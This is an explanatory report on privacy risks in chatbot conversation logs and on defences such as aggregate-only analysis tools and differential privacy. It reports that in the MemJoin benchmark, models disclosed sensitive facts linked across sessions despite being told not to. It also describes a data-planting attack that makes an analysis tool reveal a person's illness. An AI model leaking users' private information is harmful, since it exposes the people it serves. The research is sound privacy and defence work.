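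Guessing someone's age or gender takes much less information than naming them. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. They report that 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education. That figure may be too high, because they had a language model classify the messages and told it to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A question about a friend's illness could therefore count as information about the user's own health.

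The researchers then removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity. They asked the same model to infer the country, gender and age band of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

| Trait | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% (India) |
| Gender | 76% | 66% (male) |
| Age band, out of four | 52% | 40% (25–34) |

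The paper's main F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and wrong guesses, are 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Country scored highest, but some of those guesses were easy, since writing in Portuguese is a strong clue that someone lives in Brazil. Place names may also have helped. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed them, but their methods section describes that step only as part of the audit of personal information. For gender, the model did only ten percentage points better than calling everyone male.

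The model tended to mistake users for young, Western men. Of 360 women, it identified 181 correctly, mistook 165 for men and gave no usable answer for the rest. It mistook only 56 of 697 men for women. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. It also got the country wrong for about a quarter of Nigerians and nearly half of Pakistanis, usually placing them in the United States or Britain. In its explanations, the model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people. A model's explanations don't always match how it reached its answer, but these fit the errors well.

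Even a correct set of answers can fit many people. For example, tens of millions of men aged 18 to 24 live in India. The guesses help identify someone mainly when combined with rarer details.

Linking histories from different services could supply some of those details. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for education and voting preference, and YouTube searches did for religion. The researchers tested each source separately, so they didn't measure how much someone could learn by linking them.

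### Facts that no single conversation contains

Linking sessions can also reveal new information about a person whose identity is already known. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code for booking it, and in a third, the agent reads a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Only the three sessions together reveal that the user is having counselling, along with the place and date. If the user later asks for a packing list to share with someone else, the agent might mention the counselling in it.

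In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 fictional cases of this kind for a benchmark called MemJoin. They checked that the whole history revealed the sensitive fact but no single session did. They then gave a language model an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, and told it not to volunteer private details the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if the model stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts.

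The model disclosed the fact in 22.9% of cases when it had the full history, and never when it had no history. With six memory systems, which store information from past sessions and retrieve a few items for each task, it disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. These figures measure only how often the model volunteered the fact. A reader looking for it could have found it in the full history in every case.

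Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the links between records while keeping the facts. In 207 cases, they replaced the names and identifier prefixes that connected different records with labels that differed from one clause to the next, leaving the service, place and date visible. Disclosure from the full history fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that links create a risk separate from the content of the records. But removing links also made the agents less helpful on tasks that needed information from earlier sessions, and more likely to refuse.

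### Does the risk grow with the length of the history?

None of these studies measured how often an attacker could name a person from one, ten and then 100 of their conversations, but three experiments varied something similar.

| Experiment | What varied | With the least data | With the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Garimella | Share of a ChatGPT history, from 5% to 100% | Correct for country 59%, gender 73%, age 43% | Correct for country 81%, gender 76%, age 52% |
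| Lermen and colleagues | Films mentioned in both of two sets of a user's Reddit posts, from one to ten or more | 3.1% of users matched | 48.1% of users matched |
| Ko and colleagues | Known film ratings by a Netflix user, from two to eight | 79.2% of users matched | 99.0% of users matched |

The Netflix test gives the cleanest comparison, because the researchers drew different numbers of ratings at random from users' histories. They also altered some ratings and dates to imitate imperfect knowledge. But the agent had to search only 1,000 users, and the right one was always among them. The Reddit test covered 9,781 users, with the software set to be right in 90% of its matches. It compared different people, so those who mentioned ten films in both places may also have written more revealing posts about each film.

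The model could guess volunteers' gender from the first 5% of their ChatGPT histories, and later messages helped little. The volunteers had written roughly 1,000 messages each on average, so that 5% was about 50 messages, and keeping only those would barely have hidden anyone's gender. More text sometimes made the guesses worse. The model identified the country of 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories but only 81% from the whole.

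Whether someone can be named probably depends more on the length of their linked history, because each further conversation is another chance to mention a rare detail. The effect of length can level off here too. In mobile phone data, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four records of time and place singled out nearly 75% of people, and that adding more raised the share only to about 80%.

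Length also matters within a single conversation. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 conversations that users had shared through public links. Conversations of more than 15,000 characters were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain risky private information. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation.

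The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with consenting participants. Researchers could draw different numbers of conversations from each person's history, remove direct identifiers, try to name the person, and count the correct and wrong guesses. The results would help a provider decide whether linking a month of use is much safer than linking a year.

### Wrong facts and wrong names

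Thelma Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", but she told Barbaro and Zeller that she often looked up medical conditions for worried friends. The reporters had identified her correctly, yet someone reading her searches could easily have wrongly concluded that she was ill. A chatbot history can also mislead if its author is a nurse, a novelist or an anxious parent. Linking can make the mistake more convincing, because a mother who asks about her son's depression every week for a year looks more depressed than one who asks once.

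Shared accounts can cause a related error. If a couple used one AOL account, anyone who identified the wife might have blamed her for her husband's searches.

Wrongly inferred traits can distort research as well as harm individuals. About a fifth of the people Zaman and Garimella's model labelled male were women. If a safety researcher used those labels to test whether women become more dependent on chatbots than men do, the women in the "male" group would make the two groups look more alike. The women left in the "female" group might also be unrepresentative, since the model tended to mislabel women who discussed technical subjects.

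Naming the wrong person can do even more damage, and the risk depends on whether the real author is among the candidates. Suppose an attacker uses software to match 10,000 chat histories to a list of professional profiles. When an author is on the list, the software picks the right profile 50% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When an author isn't on the list, it still picks a profile 5% of the time. If all 10,000 authors are on the list, the software produces 5,000 correct matches and 500 wrong ones, so 91% of its matches are correct. If only 1,000 are on the list, it produces 500 correct matches and 500 wrong ones, so 50% are correct.

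An attacker can reduce such errors by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that 90% of their software's answers could still be correct even if only one person in 10,000 had a match on the list, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who had one. Someone looking for a culprit may accept less confident matches and so make more errors.

A provider could check a match against its own account records. If a stranger wrongly names someone as the author of a year of conversations about violence or suicide, that person, who may never have used the chatbot, may have no such records to disprove the claim.

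## Aggregate-only analysis: Anthropic Insights

Barbaro and Zeller could trace Thelma Arnold because they could read all her searches together. Anthropic Insights, the tool used in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, lets researchers study conversations without receiving any individual's records. Researchers see only descriptions of groups of similar conversations and the size of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool, which was then also called Clio.

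### How a run works

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic instructs it to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.
3. The software tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts open-ended answers into groups with similar meanings.
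4. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
6. Another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information.

Suppose a man in Leeds asks Claude how to tell his employer, a small bakery, that he has epilepsy. The first model might record that the user wanted advice on disclosing a health condition at work. A researcher would see a title such as "Advise on disclosing medical conditions to employers", the description, and a count of perhaps 340 conversations.

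Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. They didn't use differential privacy because its formal guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. Instead, they applied several imperfect protections one after another.

### Why the tool still needs an account identifier

The fourth step works only if the software can tell which conversations came from the same account. Suppose the only rule were a minimum of 50 conversations per group. A woman who asked Claude about her divorce every day for two months could meet that minimum by herself, and the group's description would summarize her divorce. The tool therefore also requires a minimum number of distinct users for each result it releases.

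Researchers receive counts of conversations, so they can't tell whether the 340 conversations about health at work came from 340 people or 100. To count distinct users, Anthropic needs only a random code for each account. The code never leaves the company, and Anthropic could delete it after each run.

A minimum number of conversations protects privacy much less than a minimum number of users. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies its January Economic Index figures, lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region, but no minimum number of users. By itself, that rule would let ten people with 20 conversations each make up all of a country's data. Even a minimum number of users is really a minimum number of accounts, so someone with five accounts counts as five users.

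### The version that leads back to accounts

Anthropic's safety staff use a version of the tool that skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and its results can be linked back to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees cannot access raw conversations in research runs. In safety runs, a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and some of them can read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules.

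The safety staff are often looking for small groups of accounts, so they can't use the minimums. Tamkin and colleagues describe one case in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

This method can link accounts without a shared identifier. A person who opens ten accounts gets ten identifiers, but the software may still group all their conversations because they contain the same request. It can also group innocent people. Thirty students with the same homework would look similar to one person with thirty accounts, which is a good reason for Anthropic's policy of not banning anyone automatically for being in a group. The method is also poor at finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

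When a research run finds misuse, Anthropic passes the group-level results to its safety team. Those results don't identify accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to look for with the version that identifies accounts.

### The 2024 privacy evaluation

Tamkin and colleagues tested the research version by having a model rate text for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the text could identify one person or a small group, 3 meant it narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 meant it identified nobody. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2. After the first model summarised them, the figure was about 1.5%. None of the final group descriptions scored 3 or below.

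The rating model correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples. The evaluation was reasonable evidence that the tool removed obvious identifiers from ordinary conversations, though it may have covered few descriptions. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimates, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions. Finding no problem in 50 descriptions is still consistent with a problem in one in 20.

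The rating model also judged each description in isolation, without the facts that a colleague or relative might already know.

### Outside researchers choose the questions

Three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude users in a pilot that Anthropic (2026) believes was the first of its kind. A Stanford lab studied how people collaborate with AI, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used Claude.ai conversations, and METR used Claude Code sessions from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot left out business customers.

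Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the process. The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the model's answers. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran them on Claude data, and its staff read every group description before sharing it. They removed or edited descriptions that were misleading, threatened privacy, or explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

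| Partner | Share of groups that Anthropic removed or edited | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic withheld all of its results because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic could object to a partner's findings only on grounds of privacy, safety, confidentiality or accuracy. It told the partners which groups it had changed and why, and later published the same results they had received.

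The studies produced findings that Anthropic might not have looked for. The Stanford lab found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves. But none of the partners could follow a user from one conversation to the next. The Oxford lab found that Claude's warmth was associated with more positive feelings in users, but without links between conversations, the lab can't tell whether those users felt any better a week later.

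METR's sample covered periods before and after a new model's release, and early results suggest that newer models save more time. Comparing the same users before and after the release would help rule out the possibility that the new model attracted people with different tasks.

### Nobody can check the labels against the text

The partners also couldn't read the conversations behind their results. If a group called "Seek reassurance about a relationship" consisted mostly of novelists' requests for help with dialogue, the Oxford researchers couldn't have found out directly. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch.

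Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks. The partners couldn't do this on Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The main workaround was to try the questions on WildChat first, but this worked only partly. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

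Anthropic also points to manual checks from 2024, in which reviewers read 200 conversations, judged 96% of the summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group. But these checks covered only what conversations were about. Anthropic says that nobody validated questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and that researchers shouldn't cite the 2024 accuracy figures for such questions. These include questions about emotional dependence, which matter most for safety.

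Errors are also likely to lean towards overstating harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in a conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for naming groups also slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, so a group of conversations about legal guidance may be named "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions, rather than the size of open-ended groups, to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends using open-ended groups to illustrate what each category contains.

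To check one of its measures, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. Few questions about users' feelings have known answers. For the rest, authorised Anthropic staff could read 200 random conversations per question and publish how often they agreed with Claude, much as they did in 2024. This would make the results far more credible, but staff would be reading users' private conversations.

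### What the audit tested

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify a user from the three studies' results, but they identified nobody. The team had the group descriptions that Anthropic later published, a document setting out the risks Anthropic wanted to guard against, and $1,000 of Claude credit.

They did recognise a popular open-source project behind one of the groups, because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Many unrelated people use the project, so this didn't identify any individual, but it shows that quite specific wording can survive every step of the process.

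Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, change how it generates descriptions, and try the team's method on its own future releases. Higher minimums will also hide rarer behaviour. With a minimum of 500 users, a behaviour found in less than 0.2% of 250,000 conversations could not appear as a separate group.

The team received an earlier version of Anthropic's published threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and be able to do. In this model, the attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, has the best AI models, and can use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to their use of Claude, or by learning something sensitive about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

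Anthropic doesn't set a fixed minimum group size. Narrowing a group to twenty real candidates would matter much less if its members like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. Not setting a minimum is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic to judge each case.

Anthropic's threat model also allows for outsiders sometimes working out a figure that Anthropic has withheld. If a group has 100 conversations, and Anthropic reports that 70% had low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the outcomes above. In its Economic Index data, Anthropic makes such deductions less certain by putting withheld results and unclassifiable conversations into a single category, so readers can't tell whether a conversation there belonged to a rare type or the model couldn't classify it.

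### Could an attacker plant conversations?

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack that neither the 2024 evaluation nor the audit had covered. They built a local copy of the tool from its published design and added invented medical conversations to ones from WildChat. They found that an attacker who already knew some facts about a person could plant conversations that caused the tool to reveal that person's illness.

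The planted conversations got past the minimum group size. Across four families of models, including Claude, the privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness.

The attack succeeded much less often as the number of other conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew the person's age, gender and five symptoms, it revealed the illness in 26% of cases among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. When it named an illness, it was always right. In the 2% of cases where it revealed the illness in the largest test, guessing from the symptoms alone would have been right about half the time.

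The tests assumed that the person's conversation was in the sample. In a real study it probably wouldn't be. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 400, someone who discussed their illness in a single conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion, and an attacker would have to plant about 400 conversations to get one analysed.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot creates new potential attackers, since researchers or their acquaintances may know about a study in advance. They add that malicious users have reportedly inserted conversations on a very large scale.

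An attacker probably could not reliably target a chosen person in a study like the pilot, mainly because of random sampling and the volume of other conversations. The minimum-user threshold provides much less protection, since an attacker who controls 99 of the 100 accounts in a group can meet a threshold of 100 and still learn about the remaining user.

### Following the same people for six months

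Anthropic also argues that combining the results of several studies wouldn't help an attacker much, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It says it would revisit this conclusion if it ran several studies on the same sample or supported longitudinal research.

If two monthly studies each sample one conversation in 400, a user with 20 conversations a month has about a 5% chance of appearing in each, and only about a 1 in 420 chance of appearing in both. So any difference between the two sets of results mostly reflects different people.

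Suppose Anthropic follows the same 12,500 accounts for six months and publishes how many of those users ask about gambling debts. Subtracting one published figure from another, as in the earlier example of the 101 lawyers, is called differencing. What differencing reveals depends on how Anthropic counts the users.

| Published figure | March | April | What subtraction reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a new random sample each month | 120 | 121 | Almost nothing, since chance alone could easily change the figure by 15 |
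| Users in the same 12,500 accounts who asked that month | 120 | 121 | The net change, which could be one arrival, or 31 arrivals and 30 departures |
| Users in the same accounts who have asked at any time since the study began | 120 | 121 | Exactly one person asked for the first time in April |

All these figures would pass a minimum of 100 users. Combined with the running total, each further breakdown could reveal another fact about the newcomer. For example, the newcomer writes in another language if the number who write in English stays at 104, and pays for Claude if the number with paid subscriptions rises from 101 to 102. The facts accumulate as they do when someone reads a linked chat history, although nobody outside Anthropic has seen any conversations.

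An attacker would still have to identify the newcomer, and wouldn't normally know which accounts were in the study. But participants who know they are taking part might tell other people. Suppose one announces online that she has withdrawn, and Anthropic recalculates its March figures without her. If the number of users asking about gambling debts falls from 120 to 119, anyone who kept the old figures knows that she asked about them. Anthropic could prevent this by never recalculating published results.

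The tool's open-ended groups would make differencing harder, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. That variation would also make them a poor way to measure change. A longitudinal study would need fixed categories, which are the most vulnerable to differencing.

Minimum-user thresholds would also hide many of the changes that a longitudinal study is meant to find. If Anthropic rated each user's dependence as low, medium or high every month, six months would give 3⁶ = 729 possible histories. If 12,500 users were spread evenly across them, each history would have about 17 users, and a minimum of 100 would hide them all. In practice, many users would probably stay at "low" throughout, and the threshold would mainly hide the people whose dependence was rising. Anthropic could instead publish one figure for everyone whose rating rose. But if a problem affected 0.15% of users,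 the sample would contain about 19 of them, and Anthropic would need to follow about 67,000 accounts to expect 100 affected users.

To follow people for six months, Anthropic would have to keep each account's ratings together for that long, which would create internal records much like OpenAI's emotional labels. It already links some data about individuals over shorter periods. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. The published threat model doesn't address the risk from such internal records, because it covers only the results that Anthropic shares with outsiders.

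The safest way to publish a six-month study would be to release one set of results at the end, with no monthly running totals. Reviewers could also check each new table against earlier ones, as they checked programs in OpenAI's clean room. But they would have to anticipate every subtraction that could reveal private information, including those that rely on facts only an attacker knows. Adding random noise to the figures, as differential privacy does, limits what any subtraction can reveal, even one the reviewers didn't foresee.

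## Differential privacy for whole user histories

In the gambling-debt example, a company that added a little random noise to each running total might publish 119 and then 122 instead of 120 and 121. Subtracting the first total from the second would no longer show whether anyone new had asked. Differential privacy makes this protection precise by limiting how much one unit of data can change the published results.

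The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra unit, such as one conversation. M is the whole procedure that turns a dataset into published results, including the noise. For every such pair, and every set E of possible results, the procedure must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

This means no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the extra unit as without it, or the other way round. The second term, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions and is often zero. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

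For example, an attacker might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the data include a particular woman's conversation about her debts. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, the published results can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. Unlike the protection from a minimum-user threshold, this limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however many fake conversations they have planted.

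The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one unit can make to the count, divided by ε. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale, so if one person can change a count by at most 1 and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

### Urania: descriptions written from keywords

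Adding noise to a written description is harder than adding it to a number. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google that avoids the problem by adding noise before any description exists:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm with built-in noise chooses a set of central points. Software assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
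3. Software adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that seem too small.
4. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list, typically of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most common.
5. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

A man in Leeds who asks how to tell the bakery where he works about his epilepsy might add one to the counts for the keywords "employment" and "health". The model that writes the description is never given his conversation, so it can't reveal more than the noisy keywords do. Anthropic Insights, by contrast, relies on models following instructions to leave out private details.

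Differential privacy makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified, non-private version of Anthropic's tool. With the least noise they tested, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and captured about 72% of the topics that the non-private version found. With the most noise, it produced about 300 groups and captured 8% of the topics. Even that strictest setting has a total ε of 5, made up of 2 for the clustering and 1 each for the keyword counts, the group sizes and the keyword list.

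When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. That is weak evidence of quality, since both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge rated them separately.

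Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. They invented 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. The attacker judged each run by how closely any published summary resembled the sensitive conversation. The attacker's score is the chance that a run with that conversation looks more suspicious than a run without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The attacker scored 0.58 against the non-private system and 0.53 against Urania.

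Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection". But with only 100 runs of each kind, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The test also used an ε of 21, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1.3 billion, so the formal guarantee can't explain why the attack did so badly. The attack was simple, and the summaries were probably too vague to reveal much.

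### One conversation or everything a user wrote

Urania defines differential privacy using two datasets that differ by one conversation. Its ε therefore limits a user's total influence only if that user has a single conversation, although Knop and Liu describe it as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions". Liu and colleagues list protecting everything a user contributed as an open problem.

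The difference is large for regular users. Suppose ε is 1 per conversation and a woman has 30 conversations. Removing each one can change the probability of a result by up to a factor of e, so removing all 30 can change it by up to a factor of e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. The ε for her whole history is therefore 30. Under this guarantee, an attacker who started with a one-in-a-million suspicion could end up almost certain.

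For example, if all 30 conversations are about her debts, they add 30 to a simple count of conversations about debt. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides one conversation well but can't hide 30.

A very small ε per conversation leaves some protection for people with many conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling probably helped keep it this low, since a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. Someone with 30 of these conversations would have an ε of at most 1.2, which is still useful protection. With 300 conversations, ε could reach 12, which allows that person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor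 of about 160,000.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues could measure how often people retried a prompt within a conversation, but not whether anyone returned for another conversation. They wanted to know whether people make more sophisticated requests with practice, but had to leave that question to future research.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), another Google system, turns conversations into a table of artificial records that preserves relationships between categories, such as which medical tests go with which symptoms. The researchers tested it on WildChat. Its privacy guarantee also covers the addition or removal of one record.

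To protect a whole history, a company can cap how much each user contributes to the totals. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, scores each text against a fixed list of concepts, with the scores for each text summing to at most 1. The method then adds up each user's scores and scales them down if they exceed the cap. If a user writes 20 conversations about loneliness and 10 about coding, and the cap is 1, they add two-thirds to the loneliness total and one-third to the coding total. The noise has to hide a change of only 1, whether the user has 30 conversations or 3,000.

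Razeghi tested this user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews. The system added noise to every concept's total, and the ten concepts it published retained nearly all the weight of the true top ten. A chatbot company would probably lose more accuracy when looking for rare problems, because noise affects small totals most.

Razeghi could not run the user-level test on a third dataset, complaints to a US consumer agency, because it had no stable identifier for each person. A company can cap someone's contributions only if it knows which records are theirs, so stronger privacy for published results requires more linking inside the company, though a temporary pseudonym is enough for this. Someone with five accounts has five caps, so their ε can be up to five times as large.

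### A weekly count published for a year

Suppose a company with 10 million users publishes how many of them its classifiers flag each week for signs of dependence, and the true count is about 15,000. The company wants a total ε of 1 for everything a user does in the year. Each user adds at most 1 to a week's count, but a user flagged every week adds 1 to all 52.

The simplest rule for combining results is to add up their ε values, so each week gets an ε of 1/52. The noise then has a scale of 52 and a standard deviation of about 74, which is negligible at about 0.5% of 15,000.

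But the noise would ruin a study of 67,000 accounts, where the classifiers might flag only 100 users a week. In about 19 weeks out of 20, the noise would shift the count by less than 156 in either direction, so the company might publish anything from −56 to 256. Even if the number of affected users doubled, the increase would be hard to see.

Lowering the cap would reduce the noise but could distort the trend. If each user could count in only four weeks of the year, the standard deviation would fall to about 5.7. But users the classifiers flagged every week would disappear from the figures after the fourth week, so a lasting problem would look like a recovery.

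Better composition rules give more accurate figures for the same guarantee. Simple addition assumes that all 52 results leak as much as possible about the same person, which is extremely unlikely. With noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and a small δ, the noise only has to grow with the square root of the number of weeks. For a δ of one in a billion, a standard formula given by Razeghi puts the standard deviation at about 47 instead of 74, and at about 93 instead of 294 over four years. Chen and colleagues use a related accounting method to combine the many small steps in their system.

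Changing what the company publishes can help much more.

| Published figures | What one user can change | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged each week, with simple composition | 52 counts, by 1 each | 74 |
| The same figures, with Gaussian noise | 52 counts, by 1 each | 47 |
| Users flagged for the first time each week | One count, by 1 | 1.4 |
| One table at the end of the year, with each user in one category | One count, by 1 | 1.4 |

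The first-time count shows how quickly the problem reaches new people, but not how long it lasts. The company could also add up the weekly figures to get a running total of everyone flagged so far. The noise in that total would have a standard deviation of about 10 by the end of the year. If the company instead added separate noise to each running total, the standard deviation would be 74 again, because someone flagged in the first week would affect all 52 totals.

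Methods for continual release slow this accumulation. The company adds noise to blocks of one, two, four, eight and more periods, then calculates any running total from a few blocks. The total after 13 weeks, for example, combines blocks of eight, four and one. Each user appears in several blocks, so each block needs more noise. For 52 weekly figures, adding up the weekly counts is more accurate, but the blocks help when there are thousands of figures. If the company updated the total every hour for ten years, the noise in the total would reach a standard deviation of about 420 with simple addition, but would stay below 100 with blocks.

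The end-of-year table is the most useful option for studying how individuals change. In the earlier example of 729 possible six-month histories with about 17 users each, a minimum of 100 users per count hid them all. With an ε of 1 for each user's whole history, the company could publish all 729 counts, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each. A history with 17 users would be easy to tell from an empty one. If most histories were empty, the noise would make two or three of them appear to have at least five users.

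### Adding noise on the user's device

All these methods require users to trust the company with accurate records. In local differential privacy, the user's device adds the noise before sending anything. This suits software that runs on a phone or in a browser better than a chatbot whose provider already receives every message.

For a yes-or-no question with an ε of 1, the device sends the true answer about 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%. The company can correct the total because it knows how often devices give the wrong answer. But because every device adds noise, the total is much less accurate than if the company added noise to the total itself. With 10 million users, a count would have a standard deviation of about 3,000 instead of 1.4. With 67,000 users, the standard deviation would be about 250, more than twice the 100 users the company was trying to count. *How to DP-fy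 Your Data* (2025) calls user-level protection with local noise "currently not practical" for training models across many people's devices.

Asking the same question every week creates another problem. If the device chose new noise each time, a user with signs of dependence would send about 38 yeses in a year and a user without them would send about 14, so the company could easily tell them apart.

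RAPPOR, which Google introduced in 2014 to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, deals with this by having the device store one noisy version of the answer and base every report on it. The device also adds new noise to each report so that the stored answer can't easily serve as an identifier. Someone who averages a year of reports can work out only the stored answer, which may be false.

This works as long as the true answer stays the same. If a user becomes dependent in June, the device needs a noisy version of the new answer. With the probabilities above, the old and new versions would differ about 61% of the time, and the user's reports would then visibly shift in June. If the answer changes every week, as the number of messages sent might, the device would keep choosing new noise, and the privacy losses would add up again. The device could protect the user by keeping the old answer,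 but then researchers would never see the change.

### Analysis inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can give more accurate results than local noise without letting the company's staff read the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that runs in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that keep their memory encrypted and let outsiders verify which program is running.

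A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A separate service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and both the service and the programs run inside secure hardware. A language model then classifies each upload, and another program counts the categories and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the secure hardware. The service also tracks and limits how often each upload contributes to a result, so the company can't weaken the privacy guarantee by repeating the same analysis.

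Google has used the system in Recorder, its voice-recording app, to find out what people record, such as business meetings or notes to themselves. The recordings come only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve the app. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) write in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that developers can change the model's question freely. Even if they wrote a question to single out one user, the noise would hide that user's effect on the counts.

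Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee for Recorder as a "user-level" ε of 1, but Cheu and colleagues count each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if all of a user's data for an analysis arrives in one upload. If a phone uploaded data daily for 30 days and all of it went into the same results, the user's guarantee could weaken to an ε of 30, as in the chatbot example.

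The system can also choose its own caps on contributions. It aims for the 83rd percentile, so roughly the most active sixth of contributors lose some of their influence. This is reasonable for a chart of popular topics, but a study of dependence would lose information about the people it most needs to understand. The system adds noise to the percentile because otherwise an attacker could mix one person's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that the percentile revealed that person's value.

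Cheu and colleagues say their secure-hardware system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the size of encrypted files or a program's running time. It also depends on the chip manufacturer not colluding with Google, and it can't protect conversations that a company also stores on its ordinary servers.

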